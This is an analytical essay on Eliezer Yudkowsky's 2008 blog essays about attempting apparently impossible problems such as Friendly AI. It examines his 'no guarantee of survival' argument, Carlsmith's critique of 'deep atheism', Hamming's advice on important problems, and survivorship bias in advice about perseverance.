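# Yudkowsky's Essays on Attempting the Impossible and Their Effect on People in AI Safety

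## The essays and the problem they were written for

Between 30 September and 8 October 2008, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published seven connected essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that nothing guarantees humanity's survival, that some problems that look impossible are worth attempting anyway, and that a person who attempts one must aim to solve it, not merely to have tried. He was thinking mainly of the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Few people worked on that problem in 2008, and the essays shaped the way many who took it up early saw their task.

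"Heroic epistemology" describes this outlook, but Yudkowsky did not use the term in the essays. Epistemology is the study of what people are entitled to believe and why, and much of the advice concerns belief, such as how far people should trust their own judgement that a problem is soluble when most experts have dismissed it. "Heroic" refers to the size of the task and to how much of it Yudkowsky expected a single person to take on. A related term from his later fiction, "heroic responsibility", means that a person is responsible for the outcome itself and cannot use having done their assigned part as an excuse.

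### Yudkowsky, his institute and his readers

Yudkowsky never attended college. The science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing and counted it as part of his charm. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California. He is now best known for a Harry Potter fan fiction and for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. The book was a New York Times bestseller, according to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

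The institute began as an effort to work towards self-improving AI, not as a safety organisation. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 1998 he wrote a long treatise on "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. Brian Atkins, who had just sold an internet company, wrote to ask whether a team of reasonable size could build one. Yudkowsky answered that it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project, and for a while they considered founding a dot-com company to raise the money. A year or two later, Yudkowsky heard about open-source software and decided that a small organisation could do at least some of the preliminary work. This led to the institute, with Atkins as its founding funder. By 2008 Yudkowsky regarded the whole strategy as wrong.

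Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors in reasoning, written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky posted more than thirty times between 3 and 31 October 2008, including a few meeting notices, according to the dated list at GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading the same material. In 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, which replaced Overcoming Bias as the place where his readers gathered. The people and groups that formed around these two blogs make up the rationalist community. Its members call his connected essays of 2006 to 2009 the Sequences, which include the seven from the autumn of 2008.

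### The change of mind behind the essays

In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted AI built as soon as possible, to start an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. He estimated that 150,000 people died each day, so bringing the explosion forward by one hour would save about 6,000 lives, which he thought was enough to justify a career. He gave no thought to what goals the AI should have, because he believed nobody could deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action.

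By 2001 he had accepted that the goals needed attention, but he pressed on regardless. That changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realised that, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the lesson as "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had previously claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake and had given reasons for tolerating it. But the possibility had never been real to him, much as a teenager who leaves his seat belt off does not quite believe that an accident could kill him.

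Yudkowsky concluded that even the best available project to build the first superhuman AI could fail, as could one that followed every rule of good science, and he saw no reason to expect humanity to survive the failure. He therefore wanted to know what kind of effort suits a problem with no safety margin. Part of his answer was to stop until he positively knew it was safe to go ahead. He reported that this was hard to say in public, because both the lay audience and other researchers wanted to see code, and anyone who admitted they were not ready to write any lost standing at once.

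One hostile reader compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it quietly all his life before putting it on paper. Nick Tarleton, a regular commenter, replied under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the approach sounds a lot better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Their disagreement depends on whether people could survive a failed attempt at advanced AI and learn from it, which no view about effort can settle.

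### What "Friendly AI" meant in 2008

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI more capable than humans whose goals are reliably good for them. *On Doing the Impossible* described the problem as producing a "provably correct Friendly AI", so a design that had only behaved well in trials would not have solved it. He also denied that anyone could build a powerful system first and add good behaviour afterwards. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", he told a commenter. He saw Friendly AI research as research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought, with large parts of the space of possible designs ruled out as unstable.

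Some of his readers wanted more than this. One complained that the blog by then had hundreds of posts discussing Friendly AI, none of which seemed to explain the term or say who the AI would be friendly to. Another asked for a formal definition and for "a quantitative anything". These complaints are fair, and they matter for the later essays too, because it is hard to tell how close anyone has come to solving a problem that nobody has stated exactly.

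Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a more practical objection in the same thread. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A cautious group would then finish second and have little influence on the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that finishing sooner was no use unless the group knew its plan would lead to a good outcome. Both points can be true, in which case the group that finishes first would not know how to build a safe AGI.

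The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not accept that the danger was so great. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he summarized the institute's case as roughly that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in ability, with disastrous results. He agreed that advanced AGI carried risks, but wrote that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the stronger claim. Yudkowsky himself told Horgan that in some conceivable worlds all of MIRI's work and worry would turn out to have been unnecessary, either because no intelligence explosion occurs or because the methods that control weaker AIs carry over well to stronger ones.

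### The seven essays in order

The series opened on 30 September with *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's account of his error. *Trying to Try* (1 October 2008) distinguished aiming to reach a goal from aiming to have tried. *Use the Try Harder, Luke* (2008) is a comic sketch in which the actor playing Luke Skywalker protests that his character gives up on a sunken spaceship far too quickly. It almost certainly dates from 2 October, because Yudkowsky says he looked up the film clip "yesterday", and the clip is the source of the line he quoted in the previous essay. *Beyond the Reach of God* (4 October 2008) is built around a thought experiment he invented "to smash my own optimism". It compares a world where God steps in when things get bad enough with a world that runs on physical law alone.

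Yudkowsky published the last three essays on 6, 7 and 8 October 2008. The first, *On Doing the Impossible*, describes how problems can stop looking impossible after years of work on them. The second, *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, distinguishes a desperate effort, a burst of willpower using familiar methods, from an extraordinary effort, which means trying methods outside one's training and habits. The last, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, asks the reader to set out to solve a problem while staying fully aware of every reason why it cannot be solved.

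Yudkowsky published another autobiographical post, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, in the middle of the run, on 5 October. LessWrong now separates the essays, placing *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in a group called "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age" and the essays on effort in another called "Challenging the Difficult". A newcomer can therefore read the advice about doing the impossible without first reading about the mistake that led Yudkowsky to it, and may take it for general advice on ambition.

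Some people read it that way from the start. The blogger Ben Casnocha (2008) recommended that essay to his readers the same month, in a post also called *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that opened with its two martial arts epigraphs. The essays have circulated for much longer within the rationalist community. Readers organised a rerun of the Sequences in 2012, with a new discussion of each post. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update links to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. A 2022 announcement of $50,000 scholarships for high-school students and a 2024 post on AI risk and mental health both link to *Use the Try Harder, Luke*. A link is weak evidence of influence, since it shows only that the writer had the essay in mind.

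### Dedication, grandiosity or distress

The essays may have made readers dedicated, so that they took up a hard and neglected problem and stayed with it for years. They may instead have made readers grandiose, with a higher opinion of their own importance or ability than the evidence supported. Or they may have left readers frightened, guilty or worn out. The same person can show all of these effects at different times, so a mixture is possible and perhaps likely.

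Yudkowsky was aware of the dangers. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that when he understood his mistake in 2002, he refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because the thought would have flattered him when his ego needed a blow. A reader called Cormac asked how far such gross failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that Yudkowsky still wrote like a man who had never admitted one. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky said that most people should stick to the possible most of the time, and that he did not want anyone to plunge needlessly into a life of permanent difficulty. He ended *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* by warning that one can lose and that losing hurts. These passages show what he intended, but readers may have skipped the warnings, or may have wanted to try the work because they were told it was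 only for exceptional people.

Examining Yudkowsky's arguments can show whether his conclusions follow from his premises and what a reader who accepted them would be committed to. We learn little from this about actual readers, because an argument can make people miserable or lead them to a useful career whether or not it is sound.

An experiment with random assignment would best separate the essays' effect from the character of the people who choose to read them. The experimenter would have to give the essays to half of a group and something else to the other half, then follow both halves for years, since Yudkowsky was writing about commitments that last decades. Existing experiments test only related questions, such as how very hard goals affect performance.

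MIRI's history shows how people with this outlook used money, staff and time, and whether they changed course when the work went badly. But Yudkowsky had helped found the institute eight years before he wrote the essays. Its ambitions may have led to the essays, so any resemblance between MIRI and the essays is not evidence of how reading them affects people.

Interviews and surveys can cover people other than the founders. An interviewer can ask whether the reading or the ambition came first and press for detail, but people tidy up their motives in hindsight, and someone who has spent ten years on AI safety may be inclined to remember a decisive moment. A researcher can use a survey to measure how common dedication or anxiety is among many more people and compare them with outsiders. If the survey found unusual anxiety in the community, the researcher still could not tell whether membership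 made people anxious or anxious people joined. Memoirs are the best source on how an idea affects a person, because the writer can trace a particular decision to a particular thought. But they come mostly from people whose experience was unusually good or bad, and they don't show how many others had the same experience.

In every source that relies on readers, the effect of the essays' advice is hard to separate from other influences. The essays combine a claim about the world, that nothing guarantees human survival, with an instruction about how to respond. A person who believes that AI may kill everybody has reason to be afraid whether or not anybody has urged him to do the impossible, and Yudkowsky's readers could also have picked up that belief elsewhere. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length about the future of AI, in an exchange later republished as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky,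 2013). Friends, employers and the rest of the Sequences also influenced these readers.

The comments on *On Doing the Impossible* give a small example of the essay's influence and of how hard that influence is to measure. In 2008 a reader, Julian Morrison, wrote that the essay had "totally changed my direction". When Yudkowsky asked which part had done so, Morrison said that he had tended to give up on even medium-hard problems, deciding that he couldn't do them, and that he now meant to push. This is direct testimony from soon after he read the essay, but it describes an intention, which he may later have dropped. About two years later another reader praised the same essay as fantastic and motivational, and added that reasoning of this kind "would only seduce someone who already thinks you are a good fellow".

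## The argument that nothing guarantees a good outcome

Yudkowsky traced his mistake of the 1990s to an assumption that everything would be all right in the end, though he would never have defended it as a claim. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he compared this assumption to the belief in God he had held as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. He argued that many atheists still reason as if somebody were protecting the world.

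The argument has five steps, although Yudkowsky did not number them:

1. In a world that a benevolent, all-powerful God watches over, there is a threshold of horror that events never cross, because God steps in first.
2. In a world where each state follows only from the previous state and a fixed set of rules, there is no such threshold unless the rules create one.
3. Our world runs on fixed rules, the laws of physics, and they contain nothing about good and bad.
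4. So the badness of an outcome does nothing, by itself, to prevent it.
5. This is as true of human extinction as of any smaller disaster.

Yudkowsky based the claim about God on his memory of believing in one. He had never expected God to fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, and he saw nothing suspicious in a God who refused requests, since good parents do so too. But few loving parents would let a car run over their toddler, however much they wanted the child to become self-reliant. People could argue about how bad things must get before God would intervene, but Yudkowsky thought that those who said God never would were only shielding their belief from disproof.

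Several readers disputed this theology in the comments. One asked why a being who can create minds at will should hesitate to destroy them. Another pointed out that God could leave every physical event alone and put things right in an afterlife, so the suffering we see does not show that nobody is protecting us. These are reasonable objections to Yudkowsky's picture of God, but he used it only as a contrast, to help readers notice which of their own thoughts make sense only in a protected world. Someone who believes in an afterlife can also accept that humanity might die out on Earth, while believing that God would put things right afterward.

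### A world that contains only rules

Yudkowsky's example of an unprotected world was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells change together, one step at a time, under three rules:

- A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, whatever it was before.
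- A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A two-by-two block of live cells with no other live cells nearby never changes. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so it stays alive. Of the twelve dead cells around the block, the eight along its sides have two live neighbours each and the four at its corners have one, so they all stay dead.

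Two live cells side by side, with nothing else nearby, both die because each has only one live neighbour. No dead cell around them has more than two live neighbours, so no new cells appear and the grid is empty after one step. Adding a third live cell directly above one of the pair would make the pattern permanent. All three cells would survive, and the empty corner of the L they form would come alive because it has three live neighbours, producing a two-by-two block that never changes.

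Nothing in the rules of Conway's Game of Life depends on what a pattern is worth. This is disturbing if a pattern can think and feel. Yudkowsky believed that one could in principle, because Life is Turing-complete, which means that a large enough pattern can carry out any computation that a computer can.

If someone ran such a program and the beings in it suffered horribly, a watchful God could intervene by altering the computer's transistors. Yudkowsky therefore asked what follows mathematically from a given set of starting conditions and rules. Even God can't change that answer, just as he can't change a sum. In such a world, someone like Genghis Khan can murder a million people and live more happily than the average person. His victims escape only if the right cells happen to be alive or dead. Yudkowsky suggested that our own world resembles this one.

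One reader thought it was a leap from computation to sentience, and others replied that it follows if physics is computable and minds are physical. Another reader made a better objection, that the three rules were the wrong place to look. A sentient being in Life would need an enormous starting pattern, which would embody its own complicated rules for handling information. Those rules might rule out a tyrant who feels no gloom at what he has done. The reader did not think this likely, but he was right that nobody can exclude it by inspecting the basic rules. It follows from the basic rules that blocks are permanent, for example, even though the rules contain nothing about blocks.

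The objection weakens the example more than the argument. If a law of fairness emerged from the rules, somebody would still have to discover it and show that it held. Nobody could assume it just because the alternative was too horrible. People in our own world have also done terrible things and died contented, which is better evidence about our world than anything in Life.

Yudkowsky overstated his conclusion when he wrote that "absolutely anything, good or bad, will happen". Physical law rules out many outcomes, just as the rules of the Game of Life rule out the death of an undisturbed block. His argument shows only that physical law doesn't rule out an outcome because it is bad. People often prevent disasters for that reason, but nothing guarantees that they will act in time.

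### Providence without God

Yudkowsky was mainly criticising people who had stopped believing in God but trusted something else in the same way. His examples were democracy, technology and "positive-sum games", which are dealings such as trade from which everyone involved can gain. Such people may admit that these things sometimes lead to harm, but they feel sure that modern democracies will never legalise torture, or that no new technology could do more damage than all earlier technology has done good. Yudkowsky thought these beliefs came from a feeling that such outcomes are not allowed, and that the clever arguments for them came afterwards.

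Yudkowsky found a similar feeling in the way people talk about history. Many people would say that if Adolf Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier on the night they conceived him, and a different sperm had fertilised the egg, somebody else would have taken Hitler's place and the Second World War would have happened in much the same way. Yudkowsky thought they said this because they could not accept that millions of lives had depended on something so small. He believed, from his own reading, that Hitler's personality had driven events, often against the advice of his generals.

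A commenter called this absurd. In 1919, when Hitler was an obscure police spy, the economist John Maynard Keynes was already warning that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing the next war. The commenter compared Europe to a dry forest where, if one match were taken away, another would start the fire. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the century would have gone substantially differently without Hitler and the war might not have happened, not that Germany would have been perfectly fine.

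Both men could be right, because a major European war might have been likely under almost any German leader, while its course and its victims depended on who that leader was. Some outcomes depend more on small accidents than others. Another reader gave the example of Zimbabwe, where inflation will rise if the government prints more money, regardless of which sperm fertilizes an egg.

The commenter is also a counterexample to Yudkowsky's account of why people hold this view. He based it on economic causes and a contemporary forecast, and he said he accepted the more general thesis that the world is unprotected. The view also offers little comfort, since it implies that a terrible war was coming whoever led Germany.

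Other readers recognised themselves in the description. One wrote that he had thought he already knew all this, but now realised that deep down he still believed the future was not really at risk. He expected daily life to distract him again soon. Yudkowsky was therefore describing a real habit of mind, but the comments cannot show how common it is.

### Possible and likely disasters

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it does not show how likely a disaster is. In the comments, Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-author on the blog, agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason, but he wanted positive arguments before he gave a large probability to the particular scenarios that worried Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that this was fair enough, but that no amount of argument would convince someone certain that everything would be fine. He had similarly written in the essay that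 people who cannot picture even one lawful universe where dreadful things happen are not yet ready "to argue probabilities".

Bayes' rule supports him on this. To update the odds of a claim, a person multiplies them by how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance starts at odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming raises those odds to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. Someone who starts at zero stays there, because zero times ten is still zero. Yudkowsky's argument could therefore matter a great deal to a person who had treated extinction as impossible, but it gives a person who already put it at 1 per cent no reason to change that estimate.

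The argument does not support any particular plan either. One commenter turned it against Yudkowsky's own recommendation of cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The commenter asked what would stop the first civilisation able to revive them from being a theocracy that tortured everyone who had tried to escape death. Nothing in an unprotected universe would prevent that. Another reader answered that cryonics was still a gamble with good odds. That is the right kind of answer, but anyone who gives it must also estimate the odds of extinction.

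The claim that our world has no protector is uncertain. A post in the magazine Phi/AI argued that Yudkowsky's predictions of extinction rest on physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical, which only 52 per cent of philosophers accept or lean towards. Extinction seems less plausible if Christian cosmology is true, or if we live in a simulation that somebody controls, because a higher power might intervene. The post concluded that people who give such views some weight should lower their estimate of the risk.

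In principle that is correct. If *p* is the probability that a protector exists who would prevent extinction, and *q* is the chance of extinction without one, the overall chance of extinction is (1 − *p*) × *q*. If *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, the overall chance is 8 per cent instead of 10.

But the post didn't consider higher powers that could make us less safe, such as people running a simulation who might switch it off. In 2008 a commenter had asked whether a universe with a God in it was really safer. Hitler had to build tanks before he could attack, which gave the Allies time to prepare, but a bored supreme being could end the world without warning. Any protector that exists also allowed the Holocaust, so its threshold for stepping in must be very high.

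### "Deep atheism" and trust based on evidence

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called the outlook behind Yudkowsky's essay "deep atheism". He defined it as a fundamental mistrust of nature as a whole, whereas shallow atheism is the belief that no good God exists. Deep atheists also look for the theist's mistake everywhere else. Yudkowsky withdrew this kind of trust from his parents, from tradition and from science as an institution, and he wrote that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until they have lost their trust in the sanity of the people around them.

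Carlsmith thought Yudkowsky conflated a rule about forming beliefs with factual judgements about trust. The rule is that nobody may dismiss a possibility because it would be too horrible. The judgements concern how far particular people, institutions and natural processes deserve trust. Carlsmith accepted the rule, but a person can follow it perfectly, examine the record of his parents or his government, and find them fairly reliable. Carlsmith complained that Yudkowsky often treats people who disagree with him about the facts as if they had broken the rule.

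Whether trust in democracy or technology is faith in disguise depends on how the person came to trust them and on what would change his mind. If some type of institution has gone a hundred years without a certain kind of failure, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a failure next year at 1 in 102, but the chance of at least one in the next hundred years at about a half. The formula assumes that the years are alike and that, before any evidence, all failure rates are equally likely. The record is a good reason to rely on the institution next year, and it is an ordinary inference that the institution probably won't fail soon. But the record is no reason to say that it will never fail, and people who say so on this evidence are doing what Yudkowsky accused them of.

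Everyone has to rely on inferences of this kind. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky was trusting the laws of physics to stay the same, and asked who was keeping the clockwork running. The laws of physics have an excellent record of staying the same. Humanity's record of survival is much less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because no surviving species could have gone extinct in the past.

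Carlsmith shared much of Yudkowsky's view of the facts. Death, disease and animal suffering were enough to persuade him that the world is not safe, and he thought Yudkowsky wrote most powerfully about death. His example was a piece about Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. He found Yudkowsky less convincing on the incompetence of other people and their institutions. Every parent is fallible, he wrote, but a child should check a parent's answer only if the child can expect to improve on it. People can end up with no parents by deciding that everyone else is a child compared with them.

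Carlsmith also doubted that the mere possibility of danger could justify constant vigilance, which uses up time and attention. Yudkowsky's fictional characters think in this vigilant way, and reading about them sometimes gave Carlsmith a sense of something "grinding and relentless and tiring". In the last essay of the same series, he warned that deep atheism can push people to seek ever more control over everything unlike themselves.

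Carlsmith looked for an argument that a bad outcome is likely, not just possible. If somebody shakes a box of sand and a good result means a sandcastle, you should guess that the result is not good, because very few arrangements of sand are castles. Yudkowsky thinks that the things people value are similarly particular, so a process that isn't aiming at them probably won't produce them. But Carlsmith admitted that this argument was far from rigorous. If a good result only means that nobody is suffering, almost any arrangement of sand is good. A guess of this kind also counts for little once there is evidence. For example, Carlsmith owns a car, even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

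Yudkowsky's fear of AI rests on applying the same thought to intelligence. He thinks a mind can be extremely capable and still want nothing that people would call good, because intelligence helps it reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Some philosophers believe there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover. If a very intelligent AI also acted on those truths, it might become good without any help. Carlsmith was sceptical of this. Either way, the case for expecting a disaster depends on claims about minds and goals that Yudkowsky did not argue for in *Beyond the Reach of God*.

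A reviewer on LessWrong returned to Carlsmith's essay two years later. He had forgotten nearly all of its details but still used the phrase "deep atheism", and he judged the essay a success for supplying it. He doubted that anyone could settle by explicit argument whether the outlook was correct, because people's general expectations about reality do not really rest on arguments they can write down. He did not want ordinary people to try to adopt it and expected no good to come of their doing so. He also thought Carlsmith had been unfair to believers in moral truth, who might compare it to mathematics on the grounds that advanced aliens would probably come up with numbers and might come up with some of our morality too.

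Another LessWrong reader argued that trust and distrust are feelings we have about people, so anyone who distrusts nature is still treating it as a person. This criticism applies to some of Yudkowsky's language, such as his "deadly dance with Nature", although he stated that the universe is neutral. In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) defined deep atheism broadly enough to cover both a hostile universe and an indifferent one. But indifference, unlike hostility, gives no reason to expect harm or any other particular outcome. Nielsen also thought that people often arrive at such a stance through personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality, and that it tends to be more emotional and instinctive than intellectual.

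### Who needs the argument, and what could change

Yudkowsky did not recommend these thoughts to everyone. He opened *Beyond the Reach of God* by advising readers who thought biases were worth keeping for the sake of happiness to consider not reading further, unless they had something to protect. Near the end, he told those who value happiness above everything else to think about their lack of protection just long enough to take some precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, getting health insurance, signing up for cryonics and perhaps sending an occasional cheque to an organisation working on risks to human survival. He said that dwelling on the fragility of life beyond that would not make them happier, and that only people who meant to take on a problem where a single failure is fatal had to face the subject fully. Some readers became distressed despite these warnings.

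He was just as firm that understanding the situation might not help. A twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to save himself from death, and knowing that the universe was neutral would not have helped him. Anyone who assumes that a sufficiently rational person must be able to find a way out is treating rationality as another guarantee of safety. Yudkowsky's argument also implies that no amount of effort is guaranteed to work, including the kind of effort he would call for later that week.

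Yudkowsky still thought people could make the world safer. They cannot change the laws of physics, but they can arrange matter to detect and stop catastrophes, much as they put up guardrails. He told commenters that he intended to "fix the universe", or at least to put some padding on his own part of it. He hoped to do this with a very powerful AI that was not a person, so that it could guard people's choices without replacing people as the adults in charge.

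An exchange in the comments shows how much such protection could achieve. A reader called Zubon argued that any chance of annihilation, however small, becomes a certainty given unlimited time. That is true if the risk stays constant. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. Others replied that the risk might fall. If it is 25 per cent in the first century and people halve it in every century after that, the chance of surviving all of them is about 58 per cent, ignoring any physical limit on how long a civilisation can last.

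One hostile commenter dismissed Friendly AI as a reaction to Yudkowsky's loss of his religion. He wrote that there was not going to be a "magical sky daddy" and that trying to make reality safe would only cause harm. Friendly AI does resemble God, and Yudkowsky's religious childhood may well have influenced what he hoped for. But that doesn't affect whether such a machine is possible, and people do make parts of reality safer, for example by developing antibiotics.

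Yudkowsky himself raised the greater difficulty. Anyone who built a machine able to protect people from fatal mistakes would have to do so without that protection.

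## When a problem that looks impossible is worth attempting

Two days after *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky wrote about why anyone would take on a problem like Friendly AI. *On Doing the Impossible* begins with the advice to "persevere", which he had heard from many successful people and misunderstood for years. He thought it meant working 14-hour days. He couldn't do that, and when the work got too hard he stopped and read or watched something, so he concluded that he lacked perseverance entirely. He changed his mind when he looked back at his years in AI and decided that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in the field that he had encountered.

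### Two meanings of "impossible"

Yudkowsky noticed that when people call something impossible, they may mean that somebody has proved it impossible from stated axioms, or only that they can't see a way to do it. He admitted that whenever he had used the word himself, he had meant only the second.

The problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts shows the difference. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can do this for every angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. But the proof applies only to those tools, and anyone allowed to put two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle.

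Physics can also show that something is impossible or very hard. Because people understand gears, they can prove that no arrangement of them will run forever. They also know roughly how stars burn, so they can tell that building a star from scratch would be hard. Yudkowsky called these bad problems to practise doing the impossible on.

People who are confused about a field, by contrast, can't judge how hard a problem is from their failure to think of a solution. They would fail whether the solution needed two years or two hundred, because they don't yet know what the work consists of. One reader of the essay suggested public-key encryption as an example. It lets people exchange secret messages even if an eavesdropper sees every message and knows exactly how the sender encoded it. That sounds contradictory until one learns that some calculations, such as multiplying two large prime numbers,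 are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse.

Confusion can hide a real impossibility just as well. People tried to trisect angles with a compass and straightedge for about two thousand years before anyone proved that they couldn't. So Yudkowsky was right that when someone can see no way to solve a problem in a field they don't understand, they have learned very little about the problem. But that is no reason to expect the problem to be soluble.

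Yudkowsky was more worried that people won't try something that seems impossible, and so never learn enough about it for it to stop seeming impossible. He called this a vicious cycle and thought he had escaped it partly by luck. When he believed that AI would take forty years and a Manhattan Project, he was driven enough to conclude that he should start sooner. He wrote that he would probably have "burst into flames" if he had understood from the beginning that the real task was to build a provably correct Friendly AI.

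### Yudkowsky's own history as evidence

As a beginner, Yudkowsky imagined that building AI would take planetary computer networks, millions of programmers and possibly augmented humans. He later saw this as a common mistake. People who don't know how to solve a problem imagine using enormous resources, which feel equal to the difficulty, so they never face the fact that they don't understand intelligence. He mentioned a man on an AI mailing list who claimed that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, and that anyone with that much money could have it at any time.

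Over the following years the individual problems frightened Yudkowsky less, but the total amount of work grew. He had left Friendly AI and a precise understanding of intelligence off his list because he thought them impossible, and he had to add them once they seemed only very difficult. Then he noticed other AI researchers calling problems "impossible" that looked fairly straightforward to him, although the same problems would have terrified him when he started.

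Yudkowsky's history shows that a feeling of impossibility can fade after a few years' work, but it can't show that the problem is any closer to being solved. A problem can look easier because a person has understood it or because they have found a mistaken way to solve it, and both feel like progress. His first example of a problem becoming less impossible is the open-source plan behind his institute, a plan he had since rejected. He had not solved Friendly AI in 2008 either.

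### Seconds, hours and years

Yudkowsky concluded that perseverance applies on three time scales. Over seconds, it means not giving up at the first sign of difficulty. Over hours, it means doing the work. Over years, it means staying with a very hard problem even though it is inconvenient and other work would bring greater personal rewards. He said he had learned to persevere reliably over seconds, still struggled constantly over hours, and found that persevering over years came naturally.

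Yudkowsky had overlooked the persistence that a hard problem requires over seconds and over years, because only the hours of work were painful. But a person can call a problem impossible in about a second, and then never start those hours of work. He also thought that most people working on general AI were unwilling to spend decades on it, and that they were mostly in the field because each believed he had found the key to finishing in five years.

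To show what people avoid in this way, Yudkowsky cited two questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask other scientists: what are the important problems in your field, and why aren't you working on them? In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled asking the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Laboratories what the important problems of their field were and, after a week or so, which important problems they were working on. Yudkowsky answered that scientists avoid important problems because these tend to look intimidating and don't promise ten publications a year, or any progress at all.

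Hamming's favourite example of courage was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wanted to prove that good codes for sending messages exist, but he didn't know how to construct one. Instead, he proved that the average performance of random codes was as good as anyone could want. At least one code must perform as well as the average, so a good code must exist.

But Hamming attached a condition that Yudkowsky left out. In a passage reproduced in *The Hamming Question*, Hamming said that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. He therefore did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important problems, and said that nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on them while he was there, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money.

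Hamming's condition seems to rule out the problems Yudkowsky was recommending, because someone who can see no way to solve a problem has no attack on it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a person first spends a limited time looking for an attack. Yudkowsky thought a year or two in a field might be enough to change how its problems looked. If the person has found nothing like an attack by then, Hamming's advice would be to keep the problem in mind and work on something else. Hamming also thought that scientists who become famous often go wrong by trying "to get the big thing right off" and neglecting the small problems from which large results grow.

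### Who should stay away

Yudkowsky thought people should save attempting the impossible for very special occasions. He declined to say that everyone should try it once in their lives for the lesson it teaches. He thought there were easier ways to win glamour and respect, and that persevering through difficulties keeps life difficult. He answered the advice to "never give up" with "Don't be ridiculous", and he called learning when to lose hope an important skill.

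Yudkowsky compared attempting an impossible problem to playing poker. In his comparison, exceptional talent is only the ante, the chips are the years of a person's life, and anyone who can't bear the thought of losing them should do something else. A professional player commented that the right term was "buy-in", since an ante is what a player puts down for a single hand. The distinction is somewhat useful, because Yudkowsky was talking about people who might spend thirty years on a problem, and someone who leaves after one year has lost only the equivalent of an ante.

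He didn't say how readers could tell whether they had the talent, or when to lose hope. Other people's opinions are not a safe guide. Hamming was unimpressed by a colleague named Clogston, asked around, heard that he had been no better in graduate school, and would have fired him. But Clogston's manager kept him on, and Clogston later invented the Clogston cable and then produced a steady stream of good ideas.

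### The people who write the advice

Advice of this kind leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose 100 people each spend five years on a different problem that looks impossible. Five of them solve their problem and 95 don't, and nobody can tell in advance which five will succeed. Afterwards, those five write essays about how they did it.

Suppose 100 people each work for years on a problem that looks impossible, and the five who succeed write honest essays about it. Someone who reads all five essays will notice that every successful person persevered. But the other 95 persevered too, so the chance of success for a person who perseveres is 5 per cent. Somebody deciding whether to start needs that figure, and the five essays do not contain it.

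Yudkowsky's own wording allows for this. He wrote that a problem may stop seeming impossible after a few years if you avoid or climb out of blind alleys and have enough native ability to make progress. His claim depends almost entirely on those two conditions. The 95 failed to meet one or the other, or had a problem nobody could have solved, and they had no way to know this when they began. Yudkowsky was not one of the five when he gave this advice in 2008. He was partway through his own attempt and did not know how it would end.

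The useful evidence would come from records all 100 people kept from the start. A researcher could compare how they chose their problems, how much they knew beforehand, how often they dropped a failing method and what they had produced by fixed dates. A partial result that a sceptical outsider could check might separate the two groups. Feeling less frightened of the problem probably would not, because most people get used to whatever they work on.

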